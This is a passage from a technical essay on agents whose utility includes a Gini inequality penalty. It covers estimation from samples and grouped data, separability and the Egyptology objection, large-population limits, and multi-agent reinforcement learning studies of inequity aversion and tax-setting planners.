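How much this matters depends on the utility function. Adding a fifth person to the example, with either nothing or 100, gives:

| Group | Mean | G | G′ | μ(1 − G′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6, 8) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
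| (0, 2, 4, 6, 8) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2 |
| (2, 4, 6, 8, 100) | 24 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 4 |

The most serious omission when estimating G is the person with 100, who raises it from 0.25 to 0.67. For an agent that maximises μ(1 − G′), overlooking the person with nothing is more serious. Missing the rich person makes the agent underestimate both the mean and the penalty, but these errors largely cancel because the richest person has no weight when κ is 1. In the group of 1,000, they cancel completely, because the lower payoff in any pair is 1 and every sample therefore gives the right value. When κ is 0.5, the rich person does have weight, so the agent's estimate again depends on whether its sample includes them.

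Even large samples can underestimate G when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous values make up much of the total. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, drew samples from a Pareto distribution with a true G of 0.833 and calculated G′ for each. G′ averaged 0.711 with 1,000 observations, 0.790 with a million and 0.802 with ten million.

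Fontanari and colleagues prefer to fit a curve to the data instead of computing the coefficient directly. A Pareto distribution has a tail exponent, which is lower when extreme values are more common, and its G equals 1/(2 × exponent − 1). An exponent of 1.1 gives the 0.833 in the simulation. Estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, gave the correct G on average with only 1,000 observations. However, the answer depends on the assumed curve. A fitted exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.1 would lower G to 0.71, as far off as the direct calculation. They propose adding a correction to the direct estimate when nobody can justify a particular curve, but advise caution because the correction also depends on an estimated exponent.

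Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and correcting the bias in the estimation of the Gini measure*, ran simulations with several distributions used to model incomes. With samples of 50 from the less skewed distributions, G′ had almost no bias. With heavy tails and high inequality, the true coefficient was up to 25% higher than the average estimate. They recommend corrections based on resampling, which means recalculating the coefficient many times from parts of the sample to see how the estimate behaves. These methods can only reuse observed payoffs, so if all 50 people in a sample have 1 unit, resampling cannot account for someone outside the sample who has 999.

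Muñoz and colleagues also warn about a formula that multiplies each payoff by the fraction of people who have that much or less. When all payoffs are different, the formula overestimates the Gini coefficient by exactly 1/n. This error hardly matters in a national survey, but for (2, 4, 6, 8) the formula gives 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Information about the total can make up for missing payoffs at the top. If everyone in a top group has more than everyone else, then

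G = (1 − p)(1 − S) × G of the rest + pS × G of the top group + (S − p)

where p is the top group's share of the population and S its share of the total payoff. An agent that sees (2, 4, 6, 8) but knows that five people share 120 units can work out that the fifth person has 100. With p = 0.2 and S = 0.833, the formula gives 0.033 + 0 + 0.633 = 0.667. Researchers can similarly take the share of the richest 1% from tax records and use a survey for everybody else. If the top group contains several people, the agent also needs to know how they divide their share, but this matters little when the group is a tiny part of the population, because p then multiplies its G.

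### Bounds from grouped data

Many income tables report only how many people fall into each bracket. The statistician Joseph Gastwirth showed in 1972 how to calculate a lower and an upper limit for G from such a table if it also gives each bracket's mean. Ogwang and Wang (2004), in *A modification of Silber's algorithm to derive bounds on Gini's concentration ratio*, explain the method. For the lower limit, everyone in a bracket receives the bracket's mean. For the upper limit, the people in each bracket are as unequal as possible, with everyone at the top or the bottom of the bracket in the proportions that preserve its mean. Each bracket then adds

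f² × (m − a)(b − m) / [μ(b − a)]

to the lower limit, where f is the share of people in the bracket, m is their mean payoff, and the bracket runs from a to b.

Suppose a table reports the incomes (2, 4, 6, 8) as two people between 0 and 5 with a mean of 3, and two people between 5 and 10 with a mean of 7. The lower limit is the G of (3, 3, 7, 7), which is 0.20. The correction for the first bracket is 0.25 × (3 × 2)/(5 × 5) = 0.06, and the correction for the second is the same. Adding both to the lower limit gives an upper limit of 0.32.

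The upper limit is slightly too high for such a small group. Reaching it would require 40% of the people in the lower bracket to have 0 and 60% to have 5, which is impossible with two people. The most unequal payoffs that fit the table are (1, 5, 5, 9), which give a G of 0.30.

Most of this precision comes from the bracket means. Without them, all four people could have 5, or their payoffs could be (0, 0, 5, 10), so G could be anywhere from 0 to 0.58. With many brackets and their means, the limits on G can be very close. Ogwang and Wang report that Gastwirth's method gave limits of 0.388 and 0.408 for a table of US incomes with ten brackets. The value calculated from the roughly 60,000 individual records behind the table was 0.401.

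Using the lower limit in place of G requires only the bracket shares and means, but the lower limit ignores changes within brackets and can move in the opposite direction from G. *Estimation of income inequality from grouped data* (2018) gives the example of Luxembourg, where G calculated from the full survey rose by one point between 2000 and 2001 while the lower limit fell from 0.256 to 0.253. In the Philippines, the lower limit rose between 1991 and 1994 although the survey G fell. An agent that relied on the lower limit would have approved of the change in Luxembourg and disapproved of the one in the Philippines.

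*Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (Banks, Glinnan and Komarova, 2025) extends the method to data in which each person has their own range and the ranges overlap. The paper applies it to the savings of 4,422 older households in England. About 86% gave an exact figure, and the rest said whether they had more or less than certain amounts. The data are consistent with any G from 0.714 to 0.792.

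Researchers usually fill in such missing figures, for example with the midpoint of the range or with the answer of a randomly chosen household in the same range. In this case, the usual methods gave estimates from 0.734 to 0.757, with standard errors below 0.01. Banks and colleagues argue that this precision comes from the rule for filling in the figures rather than from the data. Surveying more households with the same questions would shrink the standard errors but would not reveal where in their ranges the savings lie.

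Even the wider limits depend on an assumption about the richest households. The answers of 362 households gave no upper limit, so Banks and colleagues assumed that none of them had more than £300,000, although the highest exact figure from any household was £1.3 million. A higher ceiling could only raise the upper limit for G.

### Choosing with only a lower and an upper limit

Wide limits on the Gini coefficient are sometimes enough to show which of two periods was more unequal. For example, the lower limit that Banks and colleagues calculate for US incomes in 1929 is higher than current estimates for recent decades.

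The same reasoning applies to an agent's choices. If an agent with κ = 1 knows only the bracket table for (2, 4, 6, 8), then G is between 0.20 and 0.30, and μ(1 − G) is between 3.5 and 4. The agent should accept an alternative that gives everyone the same payoff if that payoff is above 4, and refuse it if the payoff is below 3.5. A smaller κ narrows the range of payoffs for which the choice is in doubt. With κ = 0.5, that range is 4.25 to 4.5.

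If the equal payoff falls within the range, the limits don't determine the choice, so the agent needs another principle. A cautious agent assumes the worst and accepts any equal payoff above 3.5. An agent that wants to minimise its largest possible regret (the value it could lose by choosing wrongly) uses the midpoint and accepts anything above 3.75. If the agent can assign probabilities to the possible payoffs, it needs only the expected value of G, since the mean is known and the value falls linearly as G rises.

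All three rules are defensible, but the cautious one counts missing information against an option, so an agent that follows it will prefer well-documented outcomes to equally good ones with poor records. For example, the agent values (2, 4, 6, 8) at 3.75 if it sees the exact payoffs and at 3.5 if it sees only the table. If the people with the poorest records are also the worst off, this would systematically disadvantage them. Using probabilities avoids this bias, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

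When two options involve the same unknown payoffs, comparing their ranges of G discards useful information. Suppose the agent can make the richest of the four people give one unit to the poorest. G is between 0.20 and 0.30 before the transfer and between 0.15 and 0.225 afterwards. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether G has fallen. But the richest person has at least 7 and the poorest at most 3, so this is a Pigou–Dalton transfer whatever the exact payoffs are, and G falls by at least 0.025 for every set of payoffs that fits the table. An agent should therefore compare its options separately for each possible set of payoffs, and use the ranges only if it can't.

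### Local samples and reference groups

The incomes people see around them are a particularly unrepresentative sample, since friends, neighbours and colleagues tend to have similar incomes. If the people with incomes of 2 and 4 live in one neighbourhood and those with 6 and 8 in another, G is 0.17 in the first and 0.07 in the second, compared with 0.25 overall. The person with 4 is the richest in their neighbourhood and the person with 6 is the poorest in theirs, so each may misjudge their position in the whole group.

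Surveys show that such errors are common. In *Misperceiving Inequality* (2018), Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman used large surveys from many countries and found that most people had little idea how unequal incomes were, how inequality was changing or where they stood. Support for redistribution was correlated with perceived rather than actual inequality. In an earlier study in Buenos Aires, Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz traced people's mistakes about their own rank to the groups they compared themselves with. Respondents who had overestimated their rank tended to want more redistribution after learning their actual rank.

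Kristoffer Hvidberg, Claus Kreiner and Stefanie Stantcheva later compared people's beliefs about income in Denmark with official records. On average, people knew the income levels of their reference groups fairly well, but those near the bottom of a group overestimated their rank and those near the top underestimated theirs. People considered inequality among co-workers and among people with the same education more unfair than inequality in the country as a whole, but these were also the groups in which they underestimated it.

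These findings make the Fehr–Schmidt model harder to use outside the laboratory. Davies thinks people might guess the incomes of those above and below them well enough, but the evidence suggests that many guesses are poor. A model of someone's behaviour should therefore use the payoffs they believe others have, while a planner who objects to inequality as such should use the actual payoffs.

A person who looks only at their neighbours may not want to compare themselves with anyone else. In that case their sample is complete, because it contains their whole reference group. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the person with 4 has a utility of 2.8 if they compare themselves only with the neighbour who has 2, and 1.6 if they compare themselves with all the others. For the person with 6, the figures are 4 and 4.13. Better data cannot determine which figure is right, because the two are calculated for different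 reference groups.

The choice of reference group can also determine whether a policy appears to raise or lower inequality. If the person with 6 gives one unit to the person with 4 in the other neighbourhood, the payoffs become (2, 5, 5, 8) and overall G falls from 0.25 to 0.225. But G rises in both neighbourhoods, from 0.17 to 0.21 in the poorer one and from 0.07 to 0.12 in the richer one. Two agents that each minimise G in their own neighbourhood would therefore both oppose the transfer, even though it makes the whole group more equal.

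People's attitudes may also depend on which group they compare themselves with. They tend to like being ahead of their co-workers. But Davies cites research by Cojocaru in 27 countries in transition from communism, which found that people disliked being either behind or ahead in comparisons with a broad group. So an agent that takes β from one kind of comparison and applies it to another may get even the sign wrong.

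An agent cannot avoid the choice by measuring each group separately and combining the results. Zagier (1983), in *Inequalities for the Gini coefficient of composite populations*, notes that the G of a merged population can't be computed from the sizes, means and Gini coefficients of its parts. For example, (2, 5, 6, 7) and (3, 3, 7, 7) both have a mean of 5 and a G of 0.20, but merging each with four people who have 5 gives a G of 0.125 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Zagier proves that the merged G is at least the population-weighted average of the groups' coefficients, which is 0.10 here. To find the actual value, the agent needs to know how the groups' payoffs overlap. Reports from separate neighbourhoods should therefore include counts by income bracket, preferably with bracket means, rather than just a coefficient for each neighbourhood. Whom the agent includes in the merged population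 also matters, since people unaffected by a choice can still change G.

### When the agent knows every payoff

An agent with complete information can calculate G exactly, but finding the allocation with the lowest G can still be hard. If the agent is dividing money, it can give everyone the same amount. With indivisible goods, it has to search through possible allocations, and there are about 10¹⁸ ways to give 30 goods to four people.

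Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2019), in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, show that finding the division of goods with the lowest G is NP-hard, even for two people who agree on the value of every good, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of goods. For two such people, G is 0 only if each receives half of the total value. An agent that could always find the lowest G could therefore always tell whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

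Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest allocating the goods one at a time, choosing the recipient who makes G lowest at each step. Suppose that two people receive goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 in that order. The first person gets the 8, and the second gets the 7 and then the 6. The first person gets the 5, which brings both totals to 13. The last good leaves them with 17 and 13, so G is 0.07. The method misses the perfectly equal division, which gives 8 and 7 to one person and 6, 5 and 4 to the other.

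Maximin, variance and Atkinson's index lead to the same search as the Gini coefficient when two people value the goods identically, because they all favour the most equal split. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. For two people and values that are small whole numbers, a computer can quickly list every total that one person could receive and pick the one closest to half of the total value. If the goods can be divided and each person's payoff grows in proportion to what they get, maximising μ(1 − κG) is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

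Minimising G can also be the wrong goal. In another example from Aleksandrov and colleagues, three people rent three cars and value them differently. One allocation gives everyone a car worth 8 to them, and another gives everyone a car worth 1, so G is 0 in both. A third gives them cars worth 3, 7 and 18, with a G of 0.36. An agent that maximises μ(1 − κG) never picks the allocation worth 1 each. It picks the one worth 8 each if κ is above 0.4, and the unequal one if κ is lower.

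If an agent learns people's values by asking them, false answers can make its estimate of G wrong. Suppose one person values two goods at 1 and 2, and a second person values them at 3 and 1. If both tell the truth, an agent that minimises G gives the first good to the first person and the second good to the second, so that each has 1. If the first person instead claims to value the goods at 0.5 and 3, swapping the goods appears to give both people 3, so the agent swaps them. The first person gets a good that is really worth 2 to them. The second person also benefits, getting 3, but the agent estimates G as 0 when it is actually 0.1.

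## When people unaffected by a choice change its value

An agent with a Gini term cannot judge a benefit from the payoff of the person who receives it. Suppose it can raise one person from 4 to 5 or another from 2 to 2.5, while two other people keep the same payoffs whatever it does. With κ at 1, its utility μ(1 − κG) is:

| The other two have | No change | Raise 4 to 5 | Raise 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
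| 6 and 8 | 3.75 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.63 | 2.69 | 2.84 |

If the others have 6 and 8, the agent helps the person with 4, who is second-poorest, because the extra unit lowers G from 0.25 to 0.23. If the others have 3 and 3, the person with 4 is the richest and the same unit would raise G from 0.13 to 0.17, so the agent helps the person with 2 instead.

The Gini agent violates separability, the property that an agent can ignore people unaffected by a choice when it ranks the options. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines separability with two populations, X and Y, and a background population, Z, that exists either way. A ranking is separable if X with Z is better than Y with Z exactly when X is better than Y. With nobody else present, the Gini agent prefers (2.5, 4) to (2, 5), but it reverses that preference when two people with 6 and 8 are added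 to each option.

People unaffected by a choice can change its value to a Fehr–Schmidt agent only when the agent's own payoff differs between the options. If its payoff is the same under every option, its gap to each unaffected person is also the same, so those gaps cancel out when the options are compared. The Gini coefficient also includes the gaps between unaffected and affected people, which change even when the agent's own payoff doesn't.

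### The Egyptology objection

Suppose the two unaffected people are ancient Egyptians. The agent can't help or harm them, but it has to find out how well off they were before it can decide whom to help today. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces this problem, known as the Egyptology objection, to the philosopher Jeff McMahan. He raised it in 1981 against average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare. Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

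The utility function μ(1 − κG) reduces to average utilitarianism when κ is 0. Unaffected people then matter only when a choice changes how many people exist. For example, the birth of a child with a payoff of 4 raises the average if everyone else has 3 and lowers it if everyone else has 5. When κ is positive, unaffected people such as the Egyptians can matter even if the agent only divides goods among people who already exist.

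Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will find it hard to leave the Egyptians out. Parfit thinks the natural scope of that view is "everyone who ever lives", so a gap in well-being between people today and Inca peasants or Stone Age hunter-gatherers counts as bad. He also imagines a world divided into two halves that don't know of each other. Either half the people have 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 145. An agent that maximises μ(1 − κG) prefers 145 for everyone if κ is above 0.2, even though the inequality causes no envy, domination or conflict between the halves.

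### Three replies

One reply is to accept that a choice's value can depend on people it doesn't affect. Segall (2016), in *Incas and Aliens*, argues that objections about long-dead Incas and worse-off aliens are much less persuasive on closer inspection. Schmidt (2024), in *Egalitarianism across Generations*, disagrees and thinks we can regret that the Incas did not have longer and healthier lives without minding that they had less than we do.

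Schmidt also compares outcomes with the same welfare levels arranged differently across generations. In a small version, two generations of two people have either (2, 8) and (2, 8) or (2, 2) and (8, 8). G over all four people is 0.30 in both cases. Many egalitarians would prefer the second, where each generation is equal, but an agent that counts everyone who ever lives is indifferent.

There is still a technical reason to let unaffected people change a choice's value. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) starts from an earlier result about rankings that obey the Pareto principle, treat everyone alike and meet a minimal condition of equity. If well-being has a common scale with no meaningful zero or unit, adding separability, which rules out this influence, leaves essentially two kinds of rule. One adds up well-being and ignores its distribution.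 The other, leximin, helps the worst-off person however much those better off lose, and looks at the next worst-off only to break ties. A rule between these two therefore has to give up separability, as the Gini form does, unless well-being has a meaningful zero.

Another reply is to restrict the comparison to certain people. The designer of an agent that divides bonuses within a company can stipulate that only employees count, but someone who objects to inequality as such needs a reason for leaving other people out.

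People unaffected by a choice might change its value because they share institutions or relationships with the people it affects. Tarsney and colleagues find it much less strange for a couple's decision to have a child to depend on the people the child will live among than on the ancient Egyptians. But Parfit doubts that inequality could be bad in itself only between related groups. Related groups are where inequality has its usual bad effects, so he suspects that people who hold this view really object to those effects or to an injustice.

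Another option is to limit the comparison by time. Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023) proposes averaging the welfare of people born in the same period and adding up the averages, so that the welfare of ancient Egyptians cannot affect whether a birth today is good. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the welfare of contemporary Egyptians across the Atlantic.

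Ranking outcomes by the sum of each period's average welfare can favour making everybody worse off. Suppose people with welfare of 21 and 31 are born in one period and a person with 11 in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone's welfare falls by 1 and the person who had 21 is born in the later period instead, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Subtracting κμG within each period doesn't help, because the only gap within a period is 10 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

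A third possible boundary is what the agent can affect. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a "causal domain restriction", which counts only people in the agent's causal future. This can bring agents with identical values into conflict. Suppose agents A and B both maximise average welfare under this restriction. A creates either one person with welfare 0, who will die before B acts, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive when B acts. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

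- If A creates the person with 0, B ignores that person and creates the one with 6. The average from A's point of view is 3.
- If A creates the person with −1, B creates the three people with 5, because the average is then 3.5 instead of 2.5.

A therefore creates the person with −1. Both agents would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with 5. That outcome has an average of 3.75 for A and 5 for B. Subtracting κMD/2 from each average changes none of these choices, so a Gini agent has the same problem.

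The remaining reply is to adopt a separable view. Tarsney and colleagues note that full separability, together with a few standard conditions, leads to a function that sums a value for each person. Prioritarianism is such a view, and a prioritarian agent no longer objects to inequality as such. If each person's value is the square root of their payoff, raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 and raising someone from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.17, however much the Egyptians had.

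Andreas Schmidt prefers to object to the effects of inequality. Doubling a person's income tends to raise their life satisfaction by about the same amount at any income level, so using $100,000 to double the incomes of twenty people who earn $5,000 each adds about twenty times as much satisfaction as using it to double the income of one person who earns $100,000. An agent can act on this without information about the past.

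### Adding one person to a large population

The choice between a Gini term and a separable function matters less when the background population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for total welfare minus a penalty equal to the number of people times MD times a constant. With payoffs in place of welfare and κ/2 for their constant, the function is

V = total payoff − (κ/2) × n × MD

This equals nμ(1 − κG), so for a fixed number of people it ranks outcomes exactly as μ(1 − κG) does.

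Suppose a background of N people has the distribution D, which gives the share of people at each payoff, and one more person joins them with a payoff of w. Let MD(w, D) be the average gap between w and the payoffs in D. The total payoff rises by w. The sum of gaps over all ordered pairs was N² × MD(D), and the newcomer adds 2N × MD(w, D) to it. The penalty is κ/2 times this sum divided by the number of people, which is now N + 1. Subtracting the old penalty from the new one shows that V changes by

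w − [N/(N + 1)] × [κ·MD(w, D) − (κ/2)·MD(D)]

As N grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the change approaches

f(w) = w − κ·MD(w, D) + (κ/2)·MD(D)

The middle term is the penalty for the gaps between the newcomer and everyone else. The last term raises the value slightly, because the existing inequality is now spread over one more person. If several people join, the gaps among them are negligible compared with their gaps to the background, so the agent can add up f(w) for each of them. With a fixed D, this is a prioritarian function.

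### What a unit of benefit is worth

Raising someone's payoff by a small amount widens their gap to everyone below them and narrows their gap to everyone above. The weight on a unit of benefit is therefore

1 + κ × (share of the background above − share below)

With κ at 0.8, the weights are:

| Share of the background below the recipient | Weight on one unit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.4 |
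| 50% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.2 |

The agent needs to know D and where the people it can affect fall within D. It no longer has to compute G for the full set of payoffs under each option, but a mistake about D can change the weight on a benefit ninefold, from 1.8 to 0.2.

Such a mistake doesn't always change the decision. If all the recipients have the same share of the background below them, their weights are equal and the agent should choose the largest total benefit, whatever that share is. The danger is greatest when the background might lie between the recipients. Parfit discusses an example of Thomas Nagel's in which a family can move to the city or to the suburbs. The city would leave a healthy child with 20 and a disabled child with 10, and the suburbs would leave them with 25 and 9. The agent compares five units for the healthy child with one for the disabled child:

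| Everyone in the background has | Value of 5 units to the healthy child | Value of 1 unit to the disabled child | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 | 9 | 1.8 | Suburbs |
| Between 10 and 20 | 1 | 1.8 | City |
| Less than 9 | 1 | 0.2 | Suburbs |

The disabled child is worse off than the healthy one in every row, but gets priority only if enough strangers have payoffs between the two children's. Andreas Schmidt calls this kind of problem the Infectiousness Objection. Egalitarians often use Nagel's family to show the appeal of caring about equality, but the comparison between the two children hardly matters once everyone who ever lived is counted.

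At least for V, an agent that is uncertain about D needs only the expected share of people above and below each recipient. For example, if the agent thinks it equally likely that everyone in a large background is above a recipient or that everyone is below them, the recipient's expected weight is the average of 1.8 and 0.2, which is 1.

A large background also removes most of the agent's concern with whether people's risks are correlated. If D is fixed and the background is large, the agent adds up a separate value for each person. In Fleurbaey's example of a hazard that threatens two people, the agent is then nearly indifferent to whether they share the same fate or exactly one of them dies.

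### The theorem's conditions

Tarsney and Thomas assume finite populations and hold D fixed while the background grows. The background size needed depends on the options. For a single recipient, nine people are nearly enough, since the weight is already 1.72 if all nine are better off. If a choice affects a billion people, the background has to be much larger than a billion. If f ranks two options as equal, the theorem doesn't determine which of them the original function ranks higher.

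The constant κ also has to be below 1 so that V respects the Pareto principle in a population of any size. A more general theorem covers other measures of inequality, as long as the penalty depends smoothly on the distribution and either grows in proportion to the population or doesn't depend on its size. It therefore also applies to μ(1 − κG), with the same weights on benefits to existing people.

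V and μ(1 − κG) can differ on whether adding a person is an improvement. Suppose a large population is split equally among payoffs of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and κ is 0.8. Adding someone raises V if their payoff is above about 1.67, but raises μ(1 − κG) only if their payoff is above 4.6, because anyone far below the mean lowers it.

Adding a person with a good but modest life can therefore lower V. In the same background, f(1) is −1.2 and f(−1) is −4.8. Adding five people with welfare 1 is then worse than adding one person with welfare −1, even if 0 marks the point below which a life is not worth living. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Strong Sadistic Addition and find that all natural views that subtract an inequality penalty imply it.

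### When rank weights shrink toward zero

Rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst-off to best-off and weights each person by rank, rather than subtracting a penalty. In the geometric version, which Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed, the person at rank k has a weight of βᵏ, where β is between 0 and 1. (This β is a discount factor, not the Fehr–Schmidt weight.) When β is one half, this version orders outcomes for a fixed group the same way as the generalised Gini function whose weights halve at each rank.

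In a Gini function, a person's weight depends on the share of people below them. In the geometric version, it depends on the number below them, so the weight of anyone above the background population, the people unaffected by the choice, shrinks toward zero as that population grows. In an example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in the background has 100, and the agent can give two further people either 99 each or 98 and 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at least 86 people in the background, an agent using the geometric version chooses 99 each, giving up 901 units for one person so that the other gains one. An agent using the function V with κ at 0.8 chooses 98 and 1,000 if the background is large.

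As the background grows, the geometric version approaches a form of leximin, which is separable but gives absolute priority to whoever is worse off. It also leads to what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. If 100 people have 100 each, adding someone with 99.9 moves each of them up one rank and shrinks their weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is so large that no number of additional people with 200 could make up for it. "This seems crazy to us", Tarsney and Thomas write. If the weights level off above zero instead, rank-discounted utilitarianism approaches total utilitarianism, provided that none of the people affected are worse off than everyone in the background.

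### How large the background is and whether it counts

About 10¹⁰ people are alive today, and about 10¹¹ have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas argue that animals make the background population far larger. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates gives 5 × 10²⁰.

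These numbers are far larger than the present human population, but not far larger than every possible future population. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, about 10¹⁷ people will live in total, and a civilisation that spread through space could be vastly larger. The background population would still be larger than that if there are many civilisations beyond our reach, since the universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever visit. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their estimate for animals.

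Arguably, a mouse should count for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth, which reduces the weighted number of past mammals to about 10¹⁶. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas also think that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of equal consideration. Even an agent that excludes all animals has a background population of past humans ten times the size of the present population.

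Restricting the comparison to the future doesn't remove the background either. Most choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, which leaves at least 10¹² mammals in the background. Even if a choice changes which animals are born, the animals belong to the background as long as the number at each level stays the same. Most people alive now or in the near future are also in the background of a choice such as how to spend a million dollars on charity.

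The distribution D is much harder to estimate than the size. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if the background consists mainly of small animals with short lives, average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, average welfare could be anything.

A background of small animals would nearly eliminate a Gini agent's concern for inequality among humans. With κ at 0.8 and only four people, a unit for the poorest counts four times as much as a unit for the richest. Suppose we add a background in which 99% rank below all four people and 1% rank between the poorest and the richest. That 1% is roughly the share of past humans if animals count by lifespan and neurons. The weights for the poorest and the richest become 0.216 and 0.2, so a unit for the poorest counts only 8% more. If every mammal counts equally, the difference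 is too small to matter.

The dependence also gives others a way to influence the agent. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who create vast numbers of creatures with welfare near zero and send evidence of them to average utilitarians in the Milky Way, who then behave almost like total utilitarians. In the example with payoffs of 2 and 4, someone who wanted the person with 4 to get the extra unit could likewise persuade a Gini agent that the two others have 6 and 8 instead of 3 and 3. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. The problem matters more if the people who report payoffs to the agent also care what it decides.

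## Learning agents with an inequality penalty in their reward

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. With practice it learns to favour actions that bring more total reward. It does not start with a list of options and everyone's payoffs, so it has to discover how its actions affect its own rewards and those of other agents. A designer can make it averse to inequality by subtracting a penalty for inequality from its reward, but has little control over how it then reduces the penalty, which it may do by sharing or by attacking whoever is ahead.

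Researchers often test such learners in sequential social dilemmas, which are simple video games where many small decisions add up to cooperation or free-riding. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Selfish learners do badly in both games because they rarely clean the river and they eat the last apples in a patch.

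### Penalties on running totals

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five learners the Fehr–Schmidt penalties for being behind and ahead. They based the penalties on running totals of reward rather than the rewards at each step, because two agents that eat equally often rarely eat at the same moment. At every step, each agent's total shrinks by a fixed percentage and then grows by its latest reward. Each agent can see everyone's total, and it loses α times its average shortfall and β times its average lead.

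Because the penalty recurs at every step, α and β mean something different here than in a one-shot game. Suppose totals shrink by 5% per step. An apple then adds 1 to the eater's total at first, 0.95 at the next step, 0.90 at the one after, and so on, for a sum of 20. If the eater stays ahead of everyone, a β of 0.05 produces penalties that add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the reward for eating the apple. In the original model, someone with a β of 0.05 is nearly selfish. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05, but these values cannot be compared with estimates for people.

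In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean consistently, and the group ate far more apples. Cleaning grows apples for the others, so an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning. The penalty for being behind didn't help. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, but fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

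In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better. Cooperating there means leaving apples alone, and an agent's lead depends so much on where the apples are that it gives the agent little guidance. An agent penalized for being behind has a reason to fine those who eat too much. With α at 5, being 10 units behind one of the four others lowers its reward by 12.5 at every step, while imposing a fine lowers it by only 1. A single agent of this kind was enough to make the whole group's harvest sustainable.

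Both effects disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. A selfish learner has trouble connecting an apple it eats now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, while an inequality penalty arrives almost at once. The penalty can therefore be useful even to a designer who cares only about the agents' total reward.

Inequity aversion also has drawbacks. The fines in Harvest destroyed much of what the group gained, and in Cleanup the agents that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to share this aversion for it to work. Running totals also count only past rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) instead applied a preference for equality to future rewards, combined it with altruism, and reported higher and more equal rewards than inequity-averse agents achieved.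 But its agents, like those of Hughes and colleagues, need to know everyone's rewards.

### A planner that maximises equality times productivity

Hughes and colleagues used the Gini coefficient G only to measure their results, but in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) it is part of what a planner maximises. The paper describes a simulated economy in which selfish agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. The planner, also a reinforcement learner, sets the tax rates, and the simulation pays the revenue back in equal shares. As the agents adapt to the taxes, the planner adjusts the rates in response.

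One version of the planner maximises equality times productivity. Productivity is the agents' total income, and equality is 1 − G′, where G′ = G × n/(n − 1). The product is therefore nμ(1 − G′), the Gini form with an inequality weight of 1 on G′. At this weight, extra income for the richest agent stops raising the planner's objective.

For four agents with incomes of (2, 4, 6, 8), the rank weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and the product of total income and equality is 13.3. If the richest agent's income rises to 100, total income rises from 20 to 112 but equality falls from 0.67 to 0.12, so the product stays at 13.3.

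The planner still benefits when the richest agent earns more, because everyone shares the tax revenue. If that agent earns another 8 and pays half in tax, each of the four agents gets 1 back and the product rises by 4, the full amount of the tax. The half that the richest agent keeps adds nothing to the product, so its income helps the planner only as a source of revenue and as an incentive to work.

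In *The AI Economist* (2020), an early version of the 2021 paper, the learned taxes increased equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11% compared with a free market, so the product of equality and productivity rose by about 31%. This product was also 16% higher than under a tax schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the 2021 paper, the advantage over the Saez schedule was 12% in a world with four agents, even though the agents had learned ways to lower their tax bills.

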